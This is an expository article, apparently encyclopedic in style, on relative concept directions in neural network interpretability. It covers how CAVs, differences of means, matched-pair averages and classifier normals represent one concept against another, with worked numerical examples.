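# Relative concept directions: representing a concept in a neural network by contrast with another concept

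## What is a concept direction, and what changes when a second concept is the comparison?

A concept direction is a vector that researchers use to represent a human concept, such as stripes, brown hair or positive sentiment, inside a neural network. To compute it, they run two groups of inputs through the network, one that shows the concept and one for comparison, and look for the direction in which the network's internal values differ between the groups. The comparison group is usually random data. If it shows a second concept instead, the result is a relative concept direction, such as brown hair relative to black hair or positive sentiment relative to negative.

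A network's raw internal values mean nothing to a human reader. A direction with a known meaning lets researchers sort inputs by concept and test whether the concept affects a prediction. In language models, they can also change the output by adding the direction to the internal values, which is called steering.

### Activations as points

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation. A layer with m neurons therefore turns any input into a list of m numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. At each layer, an image classifier produces one point per image, and a language model produces one point per token (a word or piece of a word). Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, studies a 64-dimensional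 layer of a small digit recogniser; layers in large language models have thousands of dimensions. The final layer produces the logits, which are raw scores, one for each possible answer. An image classifier has one logit for each class, and a language model has one for each token that could come next.

Inputs that share features tend to lie near each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which score high on directions for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness" and so form a cluster. The score is a projection. Projecting a point onto a vector of length one means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. The sum measures how far the point lies along the vector, regardless of its position sideways.

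In a layer with only two neurons, each image can be plotted as a point on graph paper. If striped images lie at the upper right and other images at the lower left, a straight line can separate the two groups. A linear classifier defines such a line by learning one weight per coordinate and a threshold, and it sorts each point by whether the weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds the threshold. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the threshold is 4, a striped image at (5, 5) gets a sum of 7, and a plain one at (1, 2) gets 2.2. The weights also form a vector, (0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to the line and points towards the striped images. This is the classifier's normal vector, and the weighted sum is the point's projection onto it. A third image at (9, 2) also gets 7, although it lies well away from the first, because moving parallel to the line doesn't change the projection. In a real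 layer, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of many dimensions, and most of the ways in which two activations can differ are parallel to it.

Some researchers look for a single neuron, or unit, that represents a concept such as "stripes". Others look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys both approaches and cites work by Fong and colleagues, who found that a weighted combination represents a concept better than one unit alone.

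### Stripes against random images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe a method for finding concept directions in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a direction for stripes, an analyst collects a concept set (photographs of striped things) and a comparison set (random photographs), feeds both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector normal to the classifier's decision boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

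Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the formula. Let a_j be the activations of example j, let y_j be 1 for a striped example and 0 for a random one, and let L be a loss that penalises wrong classifications. The CAV is the vector v that, together with the best offset b, minimises

Σ_j L(y_j, a_j · v + b).

This doesn't require retraining the network, and the concept need not be one of the network's classes. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, Li suggests using a support vector machine or logistic regression as the classifier and more than 50 images in each set. Kim and colleagues managed with 30 images per concept in one of their tests.

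An analyst uses an ordinary CAV to test whether a concept is present in an image. The projection measures whether the image resembles the striped examples more than it resembles an arbitrary photograph, and the vector reflects whatever distinguishes those examples. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, which they suggest may relate to the ties or suits that chief executives wear. The people who chose the photographs supplied the label "CEO", but the vector also seems to reflect the clothing in them.

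The same vector also serves to test predictions through the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images whose logit for that class rises when their activations move slightly along the CAV. Kim and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen set of images also yields a CAV. They therefore train each CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and reject it unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5. Even then, the random images affect the boundary. According to Lee, Lanza and Wermter, Nejadgholi and colleagues dropped the comparison set in their study of abusive language classifiers and averaged the activations of the positive examples to reduce the influence of the random negatives.

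A similar method for language models needs no classifier. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies it to 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. For each concept word, the method takes the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracts the mean activation over 100 unrelated common nouns, which serve the same purpose as the random photographs. The resulting vectors have 5,376 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averages 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. For random directions in that many dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, so many pairs of concepts must overlap considerably, in the same or the opposite direction.

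### Brown hair against black hair

This kind of overlap led Kim and colleagues to relative directions. They observe that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield CAVs that are far from perpendicular. They consider this natural and think an analyst can use it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this happens. In a two-dimensional activation space, the first coordinate tracks how much hair a photograph shows, and the second tracks the hair's colour, with brown positive and black negative. Random photographs average (0, 0), photographs of brown hair (10, 1) and photographs of black hair (10, −1). For simplicity, the concept direction here is the arrow from one average to another. The arrow from random photographs to brown hair is (10, 1) and the arrow to black hair is (10, −1), only about 11 degrees apart. Both arrows mostly represent hair, so a typical photograph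 of black hair scores 9.85 on the brown-hair arrow, almost as high as the 10.05 for a typical photograph of brown hair. The arrow from black hair to brown hair is (0, 2), which represents only colour because the hair coordinate cancels out.

A relative direction, v(C,D), represents concept C by contrast with concept D. To get it, the analyst fills the comparison set with examples of D. Kim and colleagues train the classifier on the activations of C and of D, and the projection of an input onto the resulting vector measures whether the input is more relevant to C or to D. It doesn't measure whether C is present. Yeh and colleagues say that relative CAVs are most useful for finding which of several concepts is most relevant to a model, rather than whether a concept is relevant at all. In the invented example, a photograph of a teapot at (0, 0) and one of hair of a medium shade at (10, 0) both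 project to zero on (0, 2), so an analyst who has only that score cannot tell which photograph shows hair.

Kim and colleagues already used relative CAVs in their original experiments. Their best-known result, that stripes matter to the class "zebra", came from comparing stripes with other textures, though it is often described, including in Li's chapter, as a comparison with random images.

Walker writes the term as "(relative) concept activation vector" and treats the vector as a displacement. With the ten handwritten digits as concepts, the vector from 7 to 0 encodes how to turn a 7 into a 0. This reading suits concepts whose absence is hard to picture. Every image in the data shows some digit, so an image without a 7 always shows another digit.

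Relative concept directions are different from relative representations and contrastive learning, despite the similar names. The "relative representations" of Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of anchor examples. Contrastive learning trains a network by pulling matching examples together and pushing others apart.

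### From word pairs to pairs of prompts

The displacement view is older than the CAV and comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector learned from the words that appear near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to the vector for "queen". It adds examples such as "biggest" minus "big" plus "small", which gives "smallest". The difference "biggest" minus "big" is a relative direction computed from one example on each side.

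Mikolov and colleagues tested this method with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions, counting only the exact word as correct. One of their two new models, trained on 320 million words, got 55% of the semantic and 59% of the syntactic questions right. That is impressive for plain subtraction, though the search excluded the words in the question, which removes some likely wrong answers. The success also depended on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, another set of word embeddings, reached a reported 75% on analogy questions but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

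Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the difference between two word vectors as a scale. They subtracted "he" from "she" in an embedding trained on Google News and projected the names of occupations onto the result. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. The order agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.51). Their reason for using a difference illustrates the case for relative directions. "Nurse" is somewhat close to both "woman" and "man" because all three words refer to humans, so its closeness to "woman" need not indicate bias, but a difference between the two distances does suggest it.

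Bolukbasi and colleagues also found two difficulties that apply to neural networks. First, different word pairs for the same contrast do not give parallel vectors, partly because some words have other uses. "Grandfather", for example, is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. They therefore took ten pairs and extracted the single direction that explained most of the variation among their differences. Second, a contrast can include another, unintended contrast. On the axis from "softball" to "football", which is nominally about two sports, "receptionist" and "waitress" fell at the softball end. By their measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

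Kim and colleagues cite this work on words as a precedent. Their relative CAV makes the same kind of comparison in the hidden layers of image classifiers, using sets of photographs instead of single words. Work on language models makes similar comparisons with whole prompts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) starts from contrast pairs, subtracting the activation for a prompt that shows the concept's negative from the activation for a prompt that shows the concept. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) subtracts the mean activation of one class from that of its opposite, for valid and invalid, plausible and implausible, and harmful and harmless examples. That paper counts an example as valid if the model labelled it valid, correctly or not, because the study concerns the model's own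 classification.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If it holds for a concept, one vector should be enough to read the concept from an activation and to change how the activation represents it.

Lee, Canby and colleagues trace the popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025. Its meaning varies between papers, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". In the strong version, every feature is a direction. This looks false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is only that some features are directions. Lee, Canby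 and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute it, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and data set. That seems right for concept directions too, and for a relative direction, the feature description has to name both concepts.

Computing a CAV is also not enough to show that the hypothesis holds. A linear classifier may separate two sets of activations perfectly, but *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee a consistent direction, one that leads from D to C for every matched pair of examples.

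The choice of pair can greatly affect how accurately a linear classifier reads a model's activations. In 2023 work described by Lee, Canby and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the state of the board from the activations of a language model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. Classifiers for white against black stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone", where "my" refers to the player whose turn it is, reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

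## How is a relative direction computed?

To compute a relative direction v(C,D), researchers record a network's activations at one layer for examples of concepts C and D, then combine the two sets of activations into a single vector. The three main methods are to train a classifier to separate the sets and take the normal to its decision boundary, to subtract one set's average from the other's, and to average the differences within matched pairs of examples. The choice of method affects what the vector contains besides the intended contrast.

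### The normal of a classifier

The classifier method is the same as for an ordinary CAV, except that Kim and colleagues put examples of D in the comparison set. In many layers of an image classifier, the activations form a grid with several values at each position, so the analyst flattens the grid into a single list before training the concept classifier. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector, so v(D,C) = −v(C,D).

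The method leaves the type of classifier open. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original TCAV software uses a linear support vector machine by default, and that its official repository also offers logistic regression. A support vector machine chooses the hyperplane with the widest gap, or margin, between the two sets. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation a belongs to C as σ(α + β · a), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and the vector β is the direction.

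In a layer with far more dimensions than there are examples, logistic regression and a support vector machine can end up with nearly the same vector. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression correctly classified every training example for all 148 concepts it tested. When the separation is perfect, lengthening the weight vector always improves the fit to the labels, so it grows without limit unless the analyst penalises its length (regularisation). Its direction still converges to the one with the widest margin, which is the direction a support vector machine finds.

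The number of classifiers grows quickly with the number of concepts compared. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) trains a linear classifier on class A against class B for every combination of two classes. Its training examples are positions within images, and it drops those with little influence on the prediction before training. It counts roughly one million classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About half are redundant in principle, because B against A is the reverse of A against B, which leaves about 500,000.

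### The difference of means

The difference of means requires no training. The formula is

v(C,D) = μ_C − μ_D,

where μ_C is the average activation over the examples of C, and μ_D is the average over the examples of D. Wenkmann and Garreau credit its use for concept vectors to a 2019 work by Martin. It also goes by the name PatternCAV, which Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, use when they set it beside other formulas.

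*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) also presents the difference of means as the solution to a fitting problem. Each example of C is labelled +1 and each example of D is labelled −1, and the problem is to find the vector w for which label × w best predicts the activations, measured by squared error. When the sets are equally large, the best w points along μ_C − μ_D, which is how the average activation changes from D to C. A classifier solves the reverse problem of predicting the label from the activations, so its normal describes how to tell C and D apart.

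Averages are also convenient when there are many concepts. With 1,000 stored averages, one subtraction gives the direction for any pair of ImageNet classes. The directions are also consistent with each other, which separately trained classifiers don't guarantee. For example, the direction from black to brown hair plus the direction from brown to blond equals the direction from black to blond.

### What the comparison removes

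Suppose an analyst has already computed ordinary directions for C and D as differences of means, using the same set N of random photographs for both. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

v(C,N) − v(D,N) = (μ_C − μ_N) − (μ_D − μ_N) = μ_C − μ_D = v(C,D).

The baseline μ_N cancels, and so does everything that C and D share on average. If μ_C = s + c and μ_D = s + d, where s is the shared part, then v(C,D) = c − d.

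The hair example from the previous section becomes more informative with a separate coordinate for each colour. Let the three coordinates measure the amount of hair, brownness and blackness. Random photographs average (0, 0, 0), brown hair averages (4, 1, 0) and black hair averages (4, 0, 1). Each of the two ordinary directions has length √17, and their dot product is 16, so their cosine similarity is 16/17, or about 0.94. They are only about 20 degrees apart. The relative direction is

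(4, 1, 0) − (4, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1).

The relative direction for brown hair versus black hair has a cosine similarity of 1/√34, or about 0.17, with the ordinary direction for brown hair, so the angle between them is about 80 degrees. A relative direction can thus be almost perpendicular to the ordinary direction for the same concept. Only about 3% of the squared length of the brown-hair direction (the square of the cosine) lies along the contrast with black hair.

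Changing the baseline changes the ordinary directions but not the relative one. If the random photographs include many people, their average might be (2, 0, 0). The ordinary directions then become (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.8. The relative direction is still (0, 1, −1).

A shared feature cancels only if its average is the same in both sets of photographs, which depends on how the analyst chose them. If the brown-haired people appear in close-ups and the black-haired people stand further from the camera, the averages might be (4, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The relative direction is then (1, 1, −1), so it also measures the amount of hair, even though the concepts "brown hair" and "black hair" share that feature equally.

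The identity can also fail because of scaling or sampling. Analysts often scale concept vectors to length one, and subtracting two such vectors does not generally give the relative direction. Suppose the original vectors are (4, 0, 3) for black hair and (4, 1, 0) for brown hair, with lengths 5 and √17. Subtracting black from brown gives (0, 1, −3), but after rescaling the difference is about (0.17, 0.24, −0.60), so the hair coordinate no longer cancels. Sampling causes an error if the analyst draws a new batch of random photographs for each concept, because the two baselines then differ slightly and their difference remains in the result. Computing μ_C − μ_D directly avoids both problems.

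Subtraction does not remove sampling noise. Schnoor and colleagues show that the covariance of the difference of means, which measures how much the vector would vary between repeated samples, is

S_C/n_C + S_D/n_D,

where S_C and S_D are the covariances of the activations within each set, and n_C and n_D are the numbers of examples. With random photographs in place of D, the analyst can make the second term tiny, because random photographs are practically free. Wenkmann and Garreau prove for several types of CAV that the variance due to the random examples falls in proportion to one over their number. Examples of a second concept are harder to get. By their account, a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50. They mention contrary concepts as an alternative comparison set but use random examples because these are easier to find.

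A relative direction is also often shorter than an ordinary one, so an error of the same size can turn it through a larger angle. In the hair example, the relative direction has length √2, about a third of the length of each ordinary direction (√17). This suggests that an analyst needs more examples of each concept when comparing two similar concepts than when comparing one concept with random data.

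### The average over matched pairs

In work on language models, the examples often come in pairs, such as two versions of one prompt. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the usual formula. If c_i and d_i are the activations for the two members of pair i, and there are n pairs, then

v(C,D) = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − d_i).

This equals μ_C − μ_D, because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the averages. If every example belongs to exactly one pair, shuffling the partners would not change the vector at all. The advantage of pairs comes from the way researchers write them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), each direction comes from about 50 pairs. Both members use the same prompt in the same template, with a behaviour expressed in one and suppressed in the other, and the method reads the activation at the prompt's final token. Topic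 and format are the same on both sides, so they contribute little to each difference. (The paper warns that researchers often use "difference of means" loosely for methods that differ in such details.)

Pairing also reduces noise. If a coordinate has variance s² in both sets, and its values in the two members of a pair have correlation ρ, then the average difference over n pairs has variance 2s²(1 − ρ)/n. For unrelated examples, ρ is 0. If the shared prompt raises ρ to 0.9, the variance is ten times smaller, so 50 pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 500 independently chosen examples of each concept.

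The difference between the members of a pair includes everything that distinguishes them, even what the analyst did not intend. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* gives the example of "king" and "queen", which can stand for male and female, words that begin with k and q, or neighbouring cards in a deck. Using many pairs helps because the accidental differences vary from pair to pair while the intended one stays the same.

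Averaging doesn't remove an accidental difference that is the same in every pair, so the analyst has to reverse it in about half of them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions and compares the activation at the letter of the desired answer with the activation at the letter of the undesired one. If the desired answer were always A, the direction would include the difference between the letters A and B. The paper therefore assigns the letters at random, so that this difference is positive in about half of the pairs and negative in the rest, and averages out.

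Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a similar remedy for true against false statements. In their sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A direction computed from these sentences alone could therefore reflect probability. Inserting "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, since a sentence like "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but has a likely ending. Marks and Tegmark train on both kinds of sentence together, which weakens the influence of features that correlate with truth in one kind and with falsehood in the other.

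If the examples don't come in pairs, a program can match them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) takes the activation of every token in a positive and a negative set of prompts and responses. For each positive activation, it finds the nearest negative one in the same batch by cosine distance and subtracts it. An activation contains information about both the token and its context, so matching similar activations should remove some of the irrelevant variation between tokens. Here the choice of partners does affect the average, because a negative activation counts once for each positive activation matched to it and is left out if it has no match. Later steps separate the resulting differences into components.

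Pairs also make it possible to limit the influence of unusually long differences. In the plain average, a pair whose activations lie far apart has more influence than a pair whose activations lie close together. *Toward a Flexible Framework* proposes dividing each difference δ_i = c_i − d_i by its length |δ_i| before adding them up:

v(C,D) ∝ Σ_i δ_i/|δ_i|.

The symbol ∝ means "in the direction of". If two differences are (1, 0) and (0, 3), their plain sum is (1, 3), which is 72 degrees from the first axis. Rescaling each difference to length 1 before adding gives (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees. Rescaling makes sense if the lengths reflect accidents of wording, but it's less appropriate if a longer difference means that the pair expresses the concept more strongly.

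The paper derives this formula by maximum likelihood, choosing the direction that makes the observed data most probable under a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for directions. The probability density of a unit vector x is proportional to exp(κ m · x), where m is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the vectors gather around it. The product of the densities for all pairs is proportional to exp(κ m · Σ_i x_i), where x_i = δ_i/|δ_i|. This is largest when m points along the sum of the x_i, which is the formula above. A second version measures the lengths after a transformation based on how the model's token embeddings vary.

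The choice of estimator seems to make little difference. The paper compared the methods on two contrasts, truthfulness (with six question-and-answer examples) and utility (with 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios). Both versions gave directions similar to the plain mean difference, particularly from the middle layers onward. The paper suggests this is because a language model's activations lie in a narrow cone.

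It also reports better accuracy than a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis of greatest variation. With LLaMA-2 chat models of three sizes, the estimator scored 1.3 to 2 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of questions with tempting false answers. However, the main accuracy results don't include the plain mean difference, so they don't establish whether rescaling helped. For now, the derivation seems more useful as a statistical justification for averaging differences than as a way to get a different vector.

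### One concept against several

A comparison set can also contain several concepts. To get a direction for stripes, Kim and colleagues put dotted and meshed images together in the comparison set. They get the directions for dots and meshes the same way, each against the other two textures.

With a difference of means, the result is an average of the two-concept directions. If there are as many dotted images as meshed ones, then

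v(stripes, dots and meshes) = μ_stripes − ½(μ_dots + μ_meshes) = ½ v(stripes, dots) + ½ v(stripes, meshes).

If 90 of 100 comparison images show dots, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the direction is mostly stripes against dots. The choice of comparison also changes the direction in the hair example. With a fourth coordinate for blondness, the averages are (4, 1, 0, 0) for brown, (4, 0, 1, 0) for black and (4, 0, 0, 1) for blond. Brown against the other two gives (0, 1, −½, −½). The amount of hair cancels as before, but this direction is 30 degrees from brown against black alone, which is (0, 1, −1, 0).

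*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of comparison. The method generates descriptions of visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" or "blue eyes", and uses a segmentation model to find the matching regions in images. It keeps the attributes that occur often enough and whose regions overlap sufficiently with the object. To represent a concept, it averages N regions that show the concept and subtracts the average of N regions that show other concepts. Elisha and colleagues call the result a CAV rather than a relative CAV, but its meaning depends on the other concepts in the collection.

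Drawing both sets from cut-out regions probably also reduces the influence of the cutting itself on the direction. Cutting a region out of an image can leave artificial edges that affect the activations. ConEx limits this with a special masking procedure. If any effect remains that is similar for all regions, the subtraction should remove it, whereas a comparison with complete random photographs would not.

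*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) handles several concepts in a language model by subtracting a common centre from every activation. The centre is the mean of the class means, so a class with many examples has no more influence than a small one. With K classes whose means average to m, one class against an equal mixture of the others gives

μ_C − (mean of the other class means) = K/(K − 1) × (μ_C − m).

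The factor K/(K − 1) affects only the length, so measuring a concept relative to the common centre gives the same direction as comparing it with all the others, weighted equally. The paper's method then finds directions along which the target class varies strongly and the other classes vary little, and projects μ_C − m onto the space they span. A weight r sets how strongly the method penalises variation in the other classes.

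### Why a classifier can give a different direction

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, shows how a classifier's normal can differ from the difference of means. Its direction is

w ∝ S⁻¹(μ_C − μ_D).

Here S is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, and vary together, among examples of the same concept. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, reduces the weight of directions in which examples of the same concept differ a lot, since a difference there is weak evidence about which concept an example shows.

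Suppose that the first of two coordinates measures how brown the hair looks, and the second measures how warm the lighting is. The lighting is the same on average in photographs of brown and of black hair, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Warm light also makes any hair look browner, so the coordinates rise and fall together within each set. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8,

S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and S⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]].

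Multiplying S⁻¹ by the difference of means, (1, 0), gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from (1, 0). The classifier now subtracts some of the warmth from the apparent brownness to correct for the light. The averages of the two sets are 1 apart along both directions, but the standard deviation of each set falls from 1 along (1, 0) to 0.6 along (1, −0.8). If the activations follow a normal distribution, the share of photographs classified correctly rises from about 69% to 80%.

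The result is a better classifier, but its normal includes lighting, which is unrelated to the contrast between brown and black hair. The difference of means removed warmth completely because the two sets had exactly the same average warmth. Features that C and D share therefore do not always cancel in a classifier's normal. A shared feature can have a large weight if it helps to correct another feature.

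The baseline need not cancel either. In the example with three hair coordinates, suppose that the coordinates vary independently within each set, with variance 1, except that the amount of hair has variance 3 among the photographs of black hair. Fisher's method averages the covariances of the two sets it compares. For brown against random, the average variance of the amount of hair is 1, and the direction is (4, 1, 0). For black against random, it is 2, which halves the hair coordinate and gives (2, 0, 1). Subtracting the second direction from the first gives (2, 1, −1), which depends more on the amount of hair than on either colour. A classifier trained directly on brown against black gives (0, 1, −1). The identity holds for Fisher's method if S is the same in all three comparisons, because the same S⁻¹ then multiplies every difference. Otherwise, getting a relative direction from a classifier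 requires training it on the two concepts themselves.

Marks and Tegmark make the same kind of argument against logistic regression. They imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and another feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. If the statements vary in that other feature, logistic regression tilts its normal to reduce the interference, and so misses the direction of truth. The difference of means finds it in this scenario. They also report that the difference of means has more effect on the model's output. To classify new data of the same kind as the training data, they still recommend multiplying the difference of means by S⁻¹, which coincides with Fisher's method.

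Their scenario assumes that the other feature is equally common among true and false statements. If it isn't, the difference of means also includes that feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues for the classifier because logistic regression uses all the training activations to optimise the separation, so it can find a better dividing direction when the line between the two averages isn't the best.

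Regularisation moves a classifier's direction between these two answers. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, in effect adds a number λ to the diagonal of S before inverting it. In the lighting example, this gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). Its angle from the difference of means is 39 degrees for λ = 0, 22 degrees for λ = 1 and 4 degrees for λ = 10. Schnoor and colleagues show more generally that, with sets of equal size, a strongly regularised ridge classifier approaches the difference of means. Two analysts using the same photographs and type of classifier can therefore get noticeably different vectors if they choose different regularisation strengths, so the strength is worth reporting.

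### FastCAV

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the support vector machine with a quicker calculation. They pool the two sets, compute the average m of all the activations and take the vector from m to the average of the concept set, scaled to length one. With equally many photographs of brown and black hair, the pooled average is (4, ½, ½), and the vector from there to brown hair is (0, ½, −½). This is half of (0, 1, −1), so it has the same direction. For sets of any size,

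μ_C − m = n_D/(n_C + n_D) × (μ_C − μ_D),

a relation that Schnoor and colleagues also give. After scaling, FastCAV and the difference of means are identical. FastCAV therefore changes the estimate compared with a trained classifier, but not compared with plain subtraction. It also includes a decision boundary, which passes through m at right angles to the vector.

FastCAV agrees with Fisher's method if S is isotropic, meaning that the examples of each concept vary equally in all directions and without correlations. Real activations are unlikely to meet this condition. Schmalwasser and colleagues call their assumptions strong, and they tested how well the methods agree in practice. On several image classifiers trained on ImageNet, they compared 60 images of each concept with 60 random images, and repeated this with 30 sets of random images. The average cosine similarity between the directions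 from FastCAV and the support vector machine was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. That is high for spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but the corresponding angles are still roughly 26 to 36 degrees.

The two methods separated concept images from random ones about equally well, with average accuracies between 0.81 and 0.95. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and finished on one large network for which the support vector machine would have needed more than four days. Its vectors also varied less when the researchers changed the random images, with an average similarity between 0.60 and 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the support vector machine. They attribute part of this gap to randomness in the software they used to train the support vector machine.

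The full version of Fisher's method usually did worse. On ResNet50, a common image classifier, Fisher's method had an accuracy of 0.72, against 0.89 for FastCAV. This is probably because there were too few examples. One of the ResNet50 layers tested has 100,352 dimensions, so its covariance matrix has about five billion distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 120 images. Ignoring the covariances can be better than estimating them badly. Fisher's method did better on the smallest vision transformer tested, with an accuracy of 0.89 against 0.83 for FastCAV.

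Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with a support vector machine using random images as the contrast. The two methods may agree less when the contrast is between two related concepts, such as brown and black hair. Both concepts differ from random images in mostly the same way, so most of that difference cancels, and the smaller difference that remains must be estimated from the same number of photographs.

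## What does a relative direction say about an input and about a prediction?

Projecting an input's activation onto a relative direction v(C,D) compares C with D in that input, but doesn't detect whether C is present. For a prediction, the dot product of the direction with the gradient of a class's logit gives the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves away from D and towards C. This rate is also relative, so a positive value doesn't show that C by itself raises the logit.

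### Ranking inputs from D to C

In the hair example with three coordinates (amount of hair, brownness and blackness), the relative direction for brown against black hair is (0, 1, −1), so an input's score is its brownness minus its blackness. A typical photograph of brown hair, with coordinates (4, 1, 0), scores 1, and a typical photograph of black hair, with coordinates (4, 0, 1), scores −1.

A photograph of a white teapot, at (0, 0, 0), scores 0 on the relative direction, and so does a portrait of two people, one with brown hair and one with black, at (4, 1, 1). The teapot also scores 0 on both ordinary directions, (4, 1, 0) for brown hair and (4, 0, 1) for black, but the portrait scores 17 on both. The relative score is the difference between the two ordinary scores, so it can't distinguish these photographs.

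An input that belongs to neither concept can still score far from zero. A brown teapot at (0, 2, 0) scores 2, twice the score of typical brown hair. A high score is good evidence of brown hair only if the analyst already knows that the photograph shows brown or black hair.

Kim and colleagues sorted images within a single class by their similarity to a concept, such as photographs of doctors by their similarity to "lab coat". Sorting within one class is a sensible precaution for relative directions too. They used cosine similarity, which can change the ranking because it divides the projection by the lengths of both vectors. A typical photograph of brown hair and a faintly brown teapot at (0, 1, 0) both project to 1 on the unscaled direction, but their cosine similarities to it are 0.17 and 0.71. The teapot ranks higher because the hair coordinate lengthens the activation for the photograph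 of hair without adding to its projection.

### Where the zero point comes from

A projection of zero means the activation, measured from the origin of the activation space, is perpendicular to the direction. The origin is the point where every neuron in the layer outputs zero, and there's no reason for it to be neutral between C and D.

Suppose that the network's brownness coordinate is 2 higher for every photograph. The averages are now (4, 3, 0) for brown hair and (4, 2, 1) for black. The relative direction is still (0, 1, −1), but typical brown hair scores 3 and typical black hair scores 1. Both scores are positive, so the sign no longer separates the colours. The natural dividing point is halfway between them, at 2. In general, the midpoint for a difference of means is

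v(C,D) · (μ_C + μ_D)/2,

and subtracting it from every score restores 1 and −1 in the example. The ranking stays the same.

A trained classifier learns its own offset, which can depend on how many examples of each concept it is trained on. Training a logistic regression on 90 photographs of brown hair and 10 of black raises its offset by about ln 9, or 2.2, compared with training on equal numbers. The classifier's probability also assumes that the input shows one of the two concepts. For the white teapot, which lies exactly at the midpoint, a balanced classifier gives a 50% probability of brown hair. That would be reasonable for an input known to show either brown or black hair, but the teapot shows neither.

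### How a prediction responds

To study a prediction, Kim and colleagues treat the logit for class k as a function h_k of the activation a at the chosen layer. The gradient ∇h_k(a) lists how fast the logit rises as each coordinate increases. The conceptual sensitivity to a direction v is

S_v(a) = ∇h_k(a) · v,

the rate at which the logit rises when the activation starts to move along v. It describes a hypothetical change to the activation, so an input can be sensitive to a concept that it doesn't show. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its inputs for which S_v(a) is positive.

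For differences of means that haven't been rescaled, v(C,D) = v(C,N) − v(D,N), where N is the set of random inputs. Taking the dot product of both sides with the gradient gives

S_{C,D}(a) = S_C(a) − S_D(a).

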